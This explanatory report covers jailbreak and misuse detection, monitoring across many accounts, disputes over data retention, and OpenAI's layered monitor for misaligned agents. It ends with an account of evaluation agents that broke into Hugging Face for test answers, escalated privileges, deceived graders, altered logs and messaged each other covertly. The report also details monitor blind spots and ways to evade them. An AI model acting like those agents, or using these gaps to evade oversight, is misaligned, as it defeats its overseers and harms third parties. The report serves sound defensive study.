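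Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind in *GuardrailAgent*. A language model compares each incoming message with stored jailbreaks and with summaries of strategies from research papers. It also compares the reply with stored replies to successful jailbreaks. The researchers selected attacks that had drawn unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model with weak safeguards, and counted how many each check missed. They did the same for two widely used products.

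| System | Attacks missed at the input | Share of those caught at the output | Attacks caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

Adding the output detector reduced GuardrailAgent's misses only from 13.7% to 11.5%. The output detector may tend to miss the same attacks as the input side, or it may be weak against attacks of every kind. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the output detector's results on attacks that the input side caught.

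The system also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, against 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean about 160,000 false alarms. The two checks together took about ten seconds and cost roughly $0.009 per query, or $90,000 a day at that volume. When Chang and colleagues changed the underlying model from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash, input-side detection on their full set of attacks fell from 93.1% to 85.6%.

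### Detectors that go out of date

A score that was accurate when measured can also be wrong a few months later, because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) studied this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

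They simulated the other 3,000 using 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random and attached a harmful question to each. Half the time they weighted the draw towards jailbreaks with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first, and half the time towards those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might follow.

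A detector trained on the first month's data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues compared it with a detector that they retrained every week on new prompts, using its own verdicts as labels. With thresholds that allowed 1% of harmless prompts to be flagged, the fixed detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks and the retrained one 0.2%. PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1%. When only 0.1% of harmless prompts could be flagged, retraining cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on the detector's own verdicts worked as well as having people label every prompt.

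Self-labelling succeeded because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector already recognised most new variants, and each one it learned helped it recognise the next. But it would label an entirely new kind of attack "harmless", and the next round of training would reinforce that mistake. The study also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it, and it covered only human-written, single-message attacks.

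The rarity of jailbreaks is another obstacle. About one in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, nearly every prompt the detector labels a jailbreak is one. At the same rate, about 99% of the jailbreak labels would be wrong on the service with 100 attempts among 10 million exchanges. Its operator would need people or a stronger model to confirm the labels before using them for training.

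Piet and colleagues designed a separate method, active monitoring, for new kinds of attack. It tests what a suspicious prompt does. When a model gives a harmful reply, another model separates the user's harmful question from the text around it. The system combines that surrounding text with ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends the combinations to a small model. The text probably works as a general-purpose jailbreak if the replies cover many types of harm, but if they all concern the original type, the small model is probably answering the original question again.

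This method needs no labelled examples of jailbreaks. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, more than the updated detector did, but it found some machine-generated attacks that the updated detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, not to retrain a detector automatically.

GuardrailAgent also adds a jailbreak to its store whenever its output side catches one that its input side missed. Starting with an empty store, it raised input-side detection from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. Detection improved quickly when attacks shared a fixed template and much more slowly when another model had rewritten each one. But the system can learn only from misses that its output side catches, and in the test on successful jailbreaks, the output side caught fewer than one in six.

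### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A detector's score on a fixed test set is an average over past attacks, and an attacker has no reason to choose attacks in the same proportions. For example, a detector that always stops 99 of 100 known methods and never stops the other one scores 99% on a test with equal numbers of each. Someone who tries the methods one after another will find the one that works within 100 attempts, then use it every time and perhaps share it.

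A fixed list of prompts also cannot reproduce how attackers learn from refusals. Developers can tune a detector on a published test set until its score is a poor guide to its performance on anything else, as happened with the injection detector that had trained on BIPIA.

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested the safety of 39 models with and without a fixed set of jailbreaks, and all of them did worse with the jailbreaks. Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular safeguard have repeatedly defeated safeguards that had survived earlier tests, including on leading commercial models.

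Scores for persistent attackers therefore need to be reported with the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tested agents against prompt injection in its Frontier Hazard Tracker and counted whether any of 15 attacks succeeded. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. If Argon's 15 attacks had equal and independent chances of success, each would have worked about 0.16% of the time, so the same defence could be reported as 2.3% or 0.16%. The chances may not be equal, however, because Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

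### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. A true failure rate above 0.1% would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests, so the testers can treat 0.1% as an upper bound with 95% confidence. Even at that rate, a service that receives 100 attempts a day would average one success every ten days.

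The bound holds only for attacks like those the testers tried. If 1% of next month's attacks were of a new kind that succeeded half the time, they alone would bring the overall failure rate to 0.5%, five times the bound. The rate would rise further as more attackers adopted the new method.

Reusing attack templates also weakens the bound. Suppose the 3,000 attempts combine 76 jailbreak templates with different questions, as the simulated part of *JailbreaksOverTime* does, and the template alone determines whether an attack works. Then the testers have run only 76 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 4%.

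*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. On two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the 1,500 attacks became a universal jailbreak. By the same arithmetic, fewer than about 0.2% of attacks assembled in these two ways, and in the same proportions, would become one.

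Results for the other two models depended heavily on how the attacks were selected. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6%) became universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). A tester who used only random combinations would have concluded that Gemini's safeguards nearly always held.

FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the two models for which it found none. The last figure appears to be the cost of the unsuccessful search. If so, the average cost of success could be well below $14,200, because a search costing that much would still fail about 5% of the time if the average were only $4,700. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI limits the result to "the scope of our testing", and it describes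 its accompanying standard as a floor for safeguards.

### Prompt logs recovered from attackers

Evidence from actual attacks is rare. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published a study of prompt logs from machines where attackers had used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found that guardrails gave little protection on any of the platforms and that most attackers got past them without sophisticated techniques.

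Some models did object. One repeatedly resisted helping a man build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version. Another attacker met a refusal and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In other logs, models asked for proof that the user had permission to test a company's systems, and one refused to change anything on a live system.

We cannot estimate a miss rate from the logs, because they come only from attackers who left them exposed, and an attacker stopped immediately by a guardrail may have left little to recover. Still, the logs raise doubts about what detectors learn from standard tests. The jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* are reusable prompts with a recognisable style, and a detector can score well by learning that style. But a request to look for weaknesses in a website may read the same whether or not the website's owner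 has agreed.

Even with the logs, Talos sometimes could not tell whether a user was working for a client. One workspace contained more than 40 findings from what appeared to be a legitimate researcher in a bug-bounty programme, which pays people to report security flaws. When experts cannot agree on whether an exchange is a bypass attempt, they cannot determine whether a flag on it is correct or a false alarm. Other attempts become recognisable only when several sessions are viewed together.

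### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Recall also weights every missed attempt equally, regardless of how much harm it does. In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a framework for ranking successful jailbreaks by the risk they pose. Kumari notes that the framework covers only cybersecurity. Assessors give each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest scores as follows.

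| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models and tools can do | Gives roughly the capabilities of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
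| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or specialised infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. Assessors combine the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how low or high the rating can go, so a jailbreak that anyone can find and use still ranks low if it gives attackers nothing new. For example, if the uncensored model that the attacker switched to could do the whole job equally well, jailbreaking the model that refused would have added no capability.

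A jailbreak's rating can change even if the technique stays the same. It can fall if freely available models improve enough that the technique no longer gives attackers an advantage, or rise if publication makes the technique easy to discover. An operator who uses the ratings to decide which misses to fix first will therefore have to repeat the assessment. A jailbreak that scores 0 may still be harmful, and the Forum leaves such cases to a platform's usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

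A common scale could also help settle disputes between researchers and developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to reports from FAR.AI, which he leads, but contest their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. The Forum's framework closely resembles the draft that Anthropic published in July, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that one was based on the other. The Forum invited comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

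## What can be seen only across many conversations and accounts?

Most of the detectors described so far check each exchange separately and store nothing about earlier ones. An attacker can therefore evade them by making sure that no single exchange looks bad enough to flag.

Repeated probing is the simplest pattern that can be seen only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A single refusal is routine, but hundreds from the same account in an afternoon suggest an attack.

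A user can also divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. The paper also reports that the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

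If the probing or the parts of a task are split across several accounts, no single account builds up a suspicious history. A defender then has to work out which sessions (single conversations with a model or single runs of an agent) belong together. The obvious way to link sessions is by account. A shared payment card, a shared network address or similar requests can connect different accounts.

### Adding up evidence from one account

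The least a system can keep about an account is a single number. In a sequential likelihood-ratio test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, that number measures how much better the account's history fits abuse than ordinary use. Suppose a detector's signal fires in 10% of abusive sessions and 1% of ordinary ones. After each session, the system adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

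signal fires: ln(0.10 / 0.01) = +2.30

signal stays quiet: ln(0.90 / 0.99) = −0.095

The system flags an account when its total reaches 6.9, which means its history is about a thousand times more probable for an abusive account than for an ordinary one. A new account starts at zero, so three consecutive firings raise it to 6.91 and flag it. If ten quiet sessions come first, the score falls to −0.95, three firings raise it only to 5.95, and a fourth is needed.

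An abusive account's score rises by an average of 0.14 per session and takes roughly 48 sessions to reach the threshold. An ordinary account's score falls by an average of 0.07 per session, and its chance of ever reaching the threshold is at most about one in a thousand, however long its owner uses it. A service with a million ordinary accounts could still have up to about 1,000 false alarms, so precision can be low here too.

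Each quiet session lowers an account's score, so an account with a long quiet history needs more signals to trigger an alarm. After 100 quiet sessions, the signal would have to fire eight times in a row. The operator can prevent this by never letting the score fall below zero, but then every ordinary account will trigger a false alarm if its owner uses it long enough.

The test assumes that sessions are independent, meaning that once we know whether an account is abusive, the result of one session doesn't help predict the next. Real sessions often violate this assumption. For example, a teacher preparing a computer security course may set off the same false alarm every day for a week. If 1% of ordinary sessions set off a false alarm and sessions are independent, three in a row will all do so one time in a million. If each false alarm raises the chance of another in the next session to 50%,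 this happens one time in 400.

Switching accounts defeats the test more directly. Someone who abandons each account after two sessions never scores above 4.61 on any of them, even if the signal fires both times. Linking the accounts restores the total, but wrong links can lower it. If the system attributes a stranger's ordinary sessions to an abuser, about 24 sessions in which the signal doesn't fire cancel one in which it does.

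### Monitors for divided tasks

The test needs a signal that fires more often in abusive sessions, and a harmful task divided into several requests may not produce one if the detector sees only one request at a time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much it helps to show a monitor the whole conversation. They started from 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. The open model Gemma 4 played the agent and simulated its tools. A second collection contained conversations in which agents had encountered a prompt injection. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on the full benchmark of about 6,200 conversations.

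They also recorded when each monitor first raised an alert. In one conversation, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that will steal passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alert between those two messages is timely, because an earlier one may interrupt innocent work and a later one comes too late to prevent the harm.

The table shows four configurations that used Gemma 4 as the monitor. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

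| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Divided tasks caught | Caught in time | Injections caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | Agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation | Intent of all the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
| Whole conversation | Agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations that a model extracts from the conversation | Whether they show harm | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

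The first and third configurations both judge the agent's action and differ mainly in how much they read. Seeing the earlier messages raised the share of divided tasks caught from 78.4% to 94.3%. The fourth did about as well with a kind of summary, so a monitor may not need the full text of a long history.

The second configuration has no result for injections because it could not get its false-positive rate below 63%. The harmless cases in that collection contain the same hostile instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent refuses to follow them, so a monitor that judges what people have written to the agent can hardly tell the two kinds of case apart.

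None of the monitors timed its alerts well on divided tasks. Nearly all the mistimed alerts came too early, often during preparation that did no harm by itself. Even the figures in the table overstate how well the monitors did, because Pramod and colleagues chose the alert threshold on the same conversations they used for scoring. Choosing it on separate conversations lowered the share caught in time by about 12 percentage points on average.

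With most models, the monitors that judge actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. But a refused request may be useful evidence of probing, so an alert can be a good reason to raise an account's score even when it is a poor reason to stop the conversation.

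The study is also limited because a single model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models rather than people marked where the harm began in the divided tasks. It covers only tasks that stay within one conversation.

### Linking sessions across accounts

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used the coding agent Claude Code against about thirty targets worldwide. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a program outside Claude divided the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

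Brown and colleagues wanted to make such connections while an attack is still in progress. To test this, they divided cybersecurity exercises among agents in separate accounts, and a standard monitor caught these attacks only about 20% of the time at modest false-positive rates. Their own monitor adds a memory that all accounts share. It handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
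2. Another model converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster of related requests. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request is suspicious by itself, or if its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

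The system adds up the highest suspicion scores in a cluster to decide when the cluster needs review. Suppose it adds the top three and the threshold is 1.5. Requests from three accounts that score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would trigger a review, although a monitor that refuses only requests scoring above 0.9 would let each of them through. Comparing a request with cluster averages takes far less computing than comparing it with every past conversation, and about 99% of requests had negligible extra delay.

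The researchers hid 50 attack tasks among harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | With shared memory | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% of attacks caught, 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations refused | 75% caught, 2.7% refused |
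| 100, stricter threshold | 66% caught, 1.5% refused | 55% caught, 1.5% refused |
| 100, looser threshold | 85% caught, 4.3% refused | 85% caught, 9.0% refused |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Earlier detection matters because a refusal at the last step would count as a success in the table even though most of the damage had been done.

Shared memory helps, but the false-positive rates are too high for automatic refusals on a large service. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, the monitor refuses about 400 harmless conversations even at the stricter threshold. Its advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and that share would be much larger on a real service. The test may also have been easier than real use because its policy treated all the security exercises as forbidden. Real traffic includes requests from students doing similar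 exercises for a course, and these could land in the same clusters as an attacker's. The results better support using the monitor to choose what human analysts should read.

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. The final version therefore checks several nearby clusters. Ambiguous examples also stayed in the memory too long and caused false alarms, so the system now removes duplicates and passes only the most suspicious entries to the reviewing model.

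In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to do. Attackers tend to reuse variants of an attack even after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Switching accounts therefore gives less protection against this monitor than against a test that scores each account separately. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the parts of a task can still complete some of them.

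### Who may keep the conversations?

A system can delete the text of a conversation and still keep an account's score or a cluster's average embedding. But in this monitor, the model that makes the final decision and the analyst who checks an alert both read earlier conversations. Those conversations are unavailable for the many business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep prompts or replies after processing a request.

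On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This includes those that customers send through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic argued that espionage and data-extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can analyse many requests together. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic keeps data for longer than 30 days only if a system has flagged it or the law requires it.

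Customers objected to the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that it overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, and that they could not opt out. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review any alerts. If another company stored their data, they would also have to notify their own customers and change contracts.

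On 19 August, OpenAI announced a different approach, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) agrees that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when attackers coordinate accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. But it says mandatory retention conflicts with many customers' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve.

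OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, leaves conversations on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. The prompts remain stored, but OpenAI's staff cannot read them unless the customer shares them. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report such material and OpenAI keeps the images for manual review.

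Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Customers pay their cloud provider for that storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

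The default is still retention for at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list that added Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new safeguards are ready.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
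| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer; no review by Anthropic staff required |
| What the developer has after an alert | The conversations themselves | The alert's category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |

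### What an alert can prove

Suppose an alert flags five accounts at a bank as possibly preparing a break-in together. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers can read the conversations and may find that the bank's security team was testing its own systems. If the accounts were abusive, Anthropic has the text to support closing them. The bank has to trust Anthropic with its data, although eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and audit logs of access.

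OpenAI could prove from its own records only that its system had raised an alert of a certain category and severity, not which prompts caused the alert or whether they justified it. An honest bank can investigate the alert and send OpenAI the conversations as part of an appeal. But a customer that set up the accounts for misuse has no reason to share the conversations, and it controls the only readable copy. OpenAI would then have to act on the alert alone or do nothing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

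In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, sees the disagreement as being about evidence. He says that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. He considers OpenAI's design feasible, since security teams have long worked with signals derived from data, but difficult to verify. He also warns that it does not give a business a forensic record, and he thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik is more positive in the same article. She thinks such designs could make it easier for banks and healthcare companies to adopt AI, depending on the details and on what regulators decide.

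Storing data separately for each customer could also make it harder to link accounts. An attacker with stolen logins at several companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's data. Anthropic mentions stolen credentials among the misuse it has seen and says detection has to correlate data across accounts. But neither company says in its announcement whether its automated systems can compare different customers' conversations. If they can't, attackers running a campaign like GTG-1002's could escape notice by using a few accounts at each of several companies.

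Outsiders also need a way to check that the automated systems reveal only what the companies say they reveal. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could test the central claim until the paper was published. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, argues in the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can provide stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

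## How do operators notice an agent working around its restrictions?

An agent can bypass a guardrail while doing an ordinary job for an honest user. OpenAI's August 2026 report on an intrusion by its own agents includes a small example from training. The company told an agent to publish a post on a local social media site and make the post show a particular time. The site's interface had no way to set the time, so the agent gained administrator rights on the machine and changed the time there. The agent then received a reward for completing the task, which can make similar behaviour more likely.

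Developers try to prevent this behaviour by training agents against it and running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists both among its defences, along with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Monitoring is meant to catch cases where these defences fail.

### What a monitor can read

The most obvious place to look is the agent's transcript, which includes its tool calls, their results and its chain of thought. Tool calls show what the agent did but often not why. If a refund agent opens a folder of passwords, it may have done so by mistake or been looking for them. The chain of thought may show the agent's reason, sometimes before it acts. During the July intrusion, for example, agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, including by altering their own logs.

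A transcript can be incomplete because a program that an agent starts may keep running and contact other machines without the model processing any of that traffic. Network records show which machines communicated and how much data they exchanged. Identity records show which account or key made a request and what permission it used. If someone or something uses a refund agent's key to open the payroll database, the identity record will show it even if payroll never appears in the transcript.

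Network and identity records do not depend on what the agent reports about itself, but they can be hard to interpret on their own. In May 2026, about two months before the intrusion, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They used credentials OpenAI had given them for downloading software, so their access looked legitimate.

### Review before and after an action

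Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an auto-review mode. When a tool call needs elevated permissions, another model examines it before it runs and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm, so a correct verdict prevents the harm. But reviews delay the agent and false alarms interrupt it, so reviewing every call could make the agent tedious to use. Auto-review would also miss an agent that did damage through a series of calls needing no special permission.

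OpenAI's March 2026 monitor for internal coding agents used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the tool calls and reasoning after a session ended, and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). A reviewer with the whole session can recognise a pattern that no single call reveals, and the reviewer's mistakes do not delay the agent. But the review comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, and if a session lasts two days, actions at the start are not reviewed until two days later.

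To choose between checking an action before it runs and monitoring the agent as it works, operators can ask how quickly the action could do harm and whether anyone could reverse it. A $10,000 refund may leave the shop's account within seconds, so the check has to happen before the refund is issued. A research agent that spends two days looking for a way out of its sandbox gives people time to stop it, if a monitor reads the transcript while the agent is still working.

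### OpenAI's layered monitor

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitor that examines agents' work as it happens. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating a test. The monitor is a cascade of four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human responders.

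According to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account in Diario TI, the system covers all internal Codex traffic. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, it also covers every evaluation, every environment with tools and every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks).

Layer 0 uses activation probes to read the model's internal state with little extra computation. SecurityWeek reported in August that the probes examine every token the model generates. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage to catch as much as possible. It is still studying whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also forwards a random 5% of the activity they do not flag.

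The 5% sample is more useful for measuring the probes' misses than for catching them. If the probes miss 60 incidents in a month, the sample will include only three of them on average. But if the later layers find those three, OpenAI can multiply by 20 to estimate that the probes missed about 60. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175. An agent that misbehaves repeatedly is easier to catch. If it misbehaves in 14 stretches of activity, each with an independent 5% chance of being sampled, the chance that at least one reaches the next layer is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

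Internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models, skip the layer 0 probes and go straight to layer 1. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. If the probes would flag most of this traffic anyway, screening it first would save little computing. Skipping them also ensures that a probe's mistake cannot keep a case from the reviewer.

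In layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. For traffic that skips layer 0, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. The check at each summary matters because the agent continues from the summary, which may omit the suspicious part. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, since a single turn can last much longer.

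The choice of reviewing model affects recall. Diario TI reports that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI acknowledges that it had optimised the instructions for Sol. A reviewer closely related to the agent may also make the same mistakes, so if both misread a vague instruction as permission, the reviewer will not flag the violation.

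When layer 1 flags something, an investigative agent in layer 2 looks at the wider context. It can read the monitored agent's earlier transcripts, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It can also check the purpose of an evaluation, which matters because scanning a network for weaknesses is misconduct in a spreadsheet task but may be the assignment in a hacking test. OpenAI uses a security investigator for incidents that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, and an alignment investigator for behaviour that deserves study even if it is not immediately dangerous.

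Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents. If an agent sends a request to an outside server, for example, the transcript may not show whether it got through, but the network log can. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses this layer for sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. For work that skips layer 3, the investigator in layer 2 can alert a person directly.

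High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Checks run every 30 minutes, so people could learn of an escape as much as 45 minutes after it happened, plus the time the reviewing models need. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

False alarms limit how widely OpenAI can use urgent alerts. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex use. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

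Customers get a more limited version, which monitors outside use of tools by models that exceed OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the service supports it, it can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have it alert their own security teams. It covers only one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces, and zero-data-retention agreements can limit the context it reads. A shop renting a model for its refund agent would therefore still need to watch its own tool calls, network and identity records.

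### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test they were taking. The test, ExploitGym, is an internal evaluation of whether a model can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left out its production safeguards, including its cybersecurity classifiers, production system prompts and auto-review. Diario TI adds that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were also inactive. The incident is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI supervised its research than of how the safeguards on its products perform.

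| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network services | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package server failed | Found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
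| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and established the link |

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and none of the three alerts was about that company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were affected. Three days later, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and that OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

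The agents continued after the alert of 27 June because the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Responders had already traced the scan correctly to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The scan may have looked less serious because network scans are unsurprising in a hacking test.

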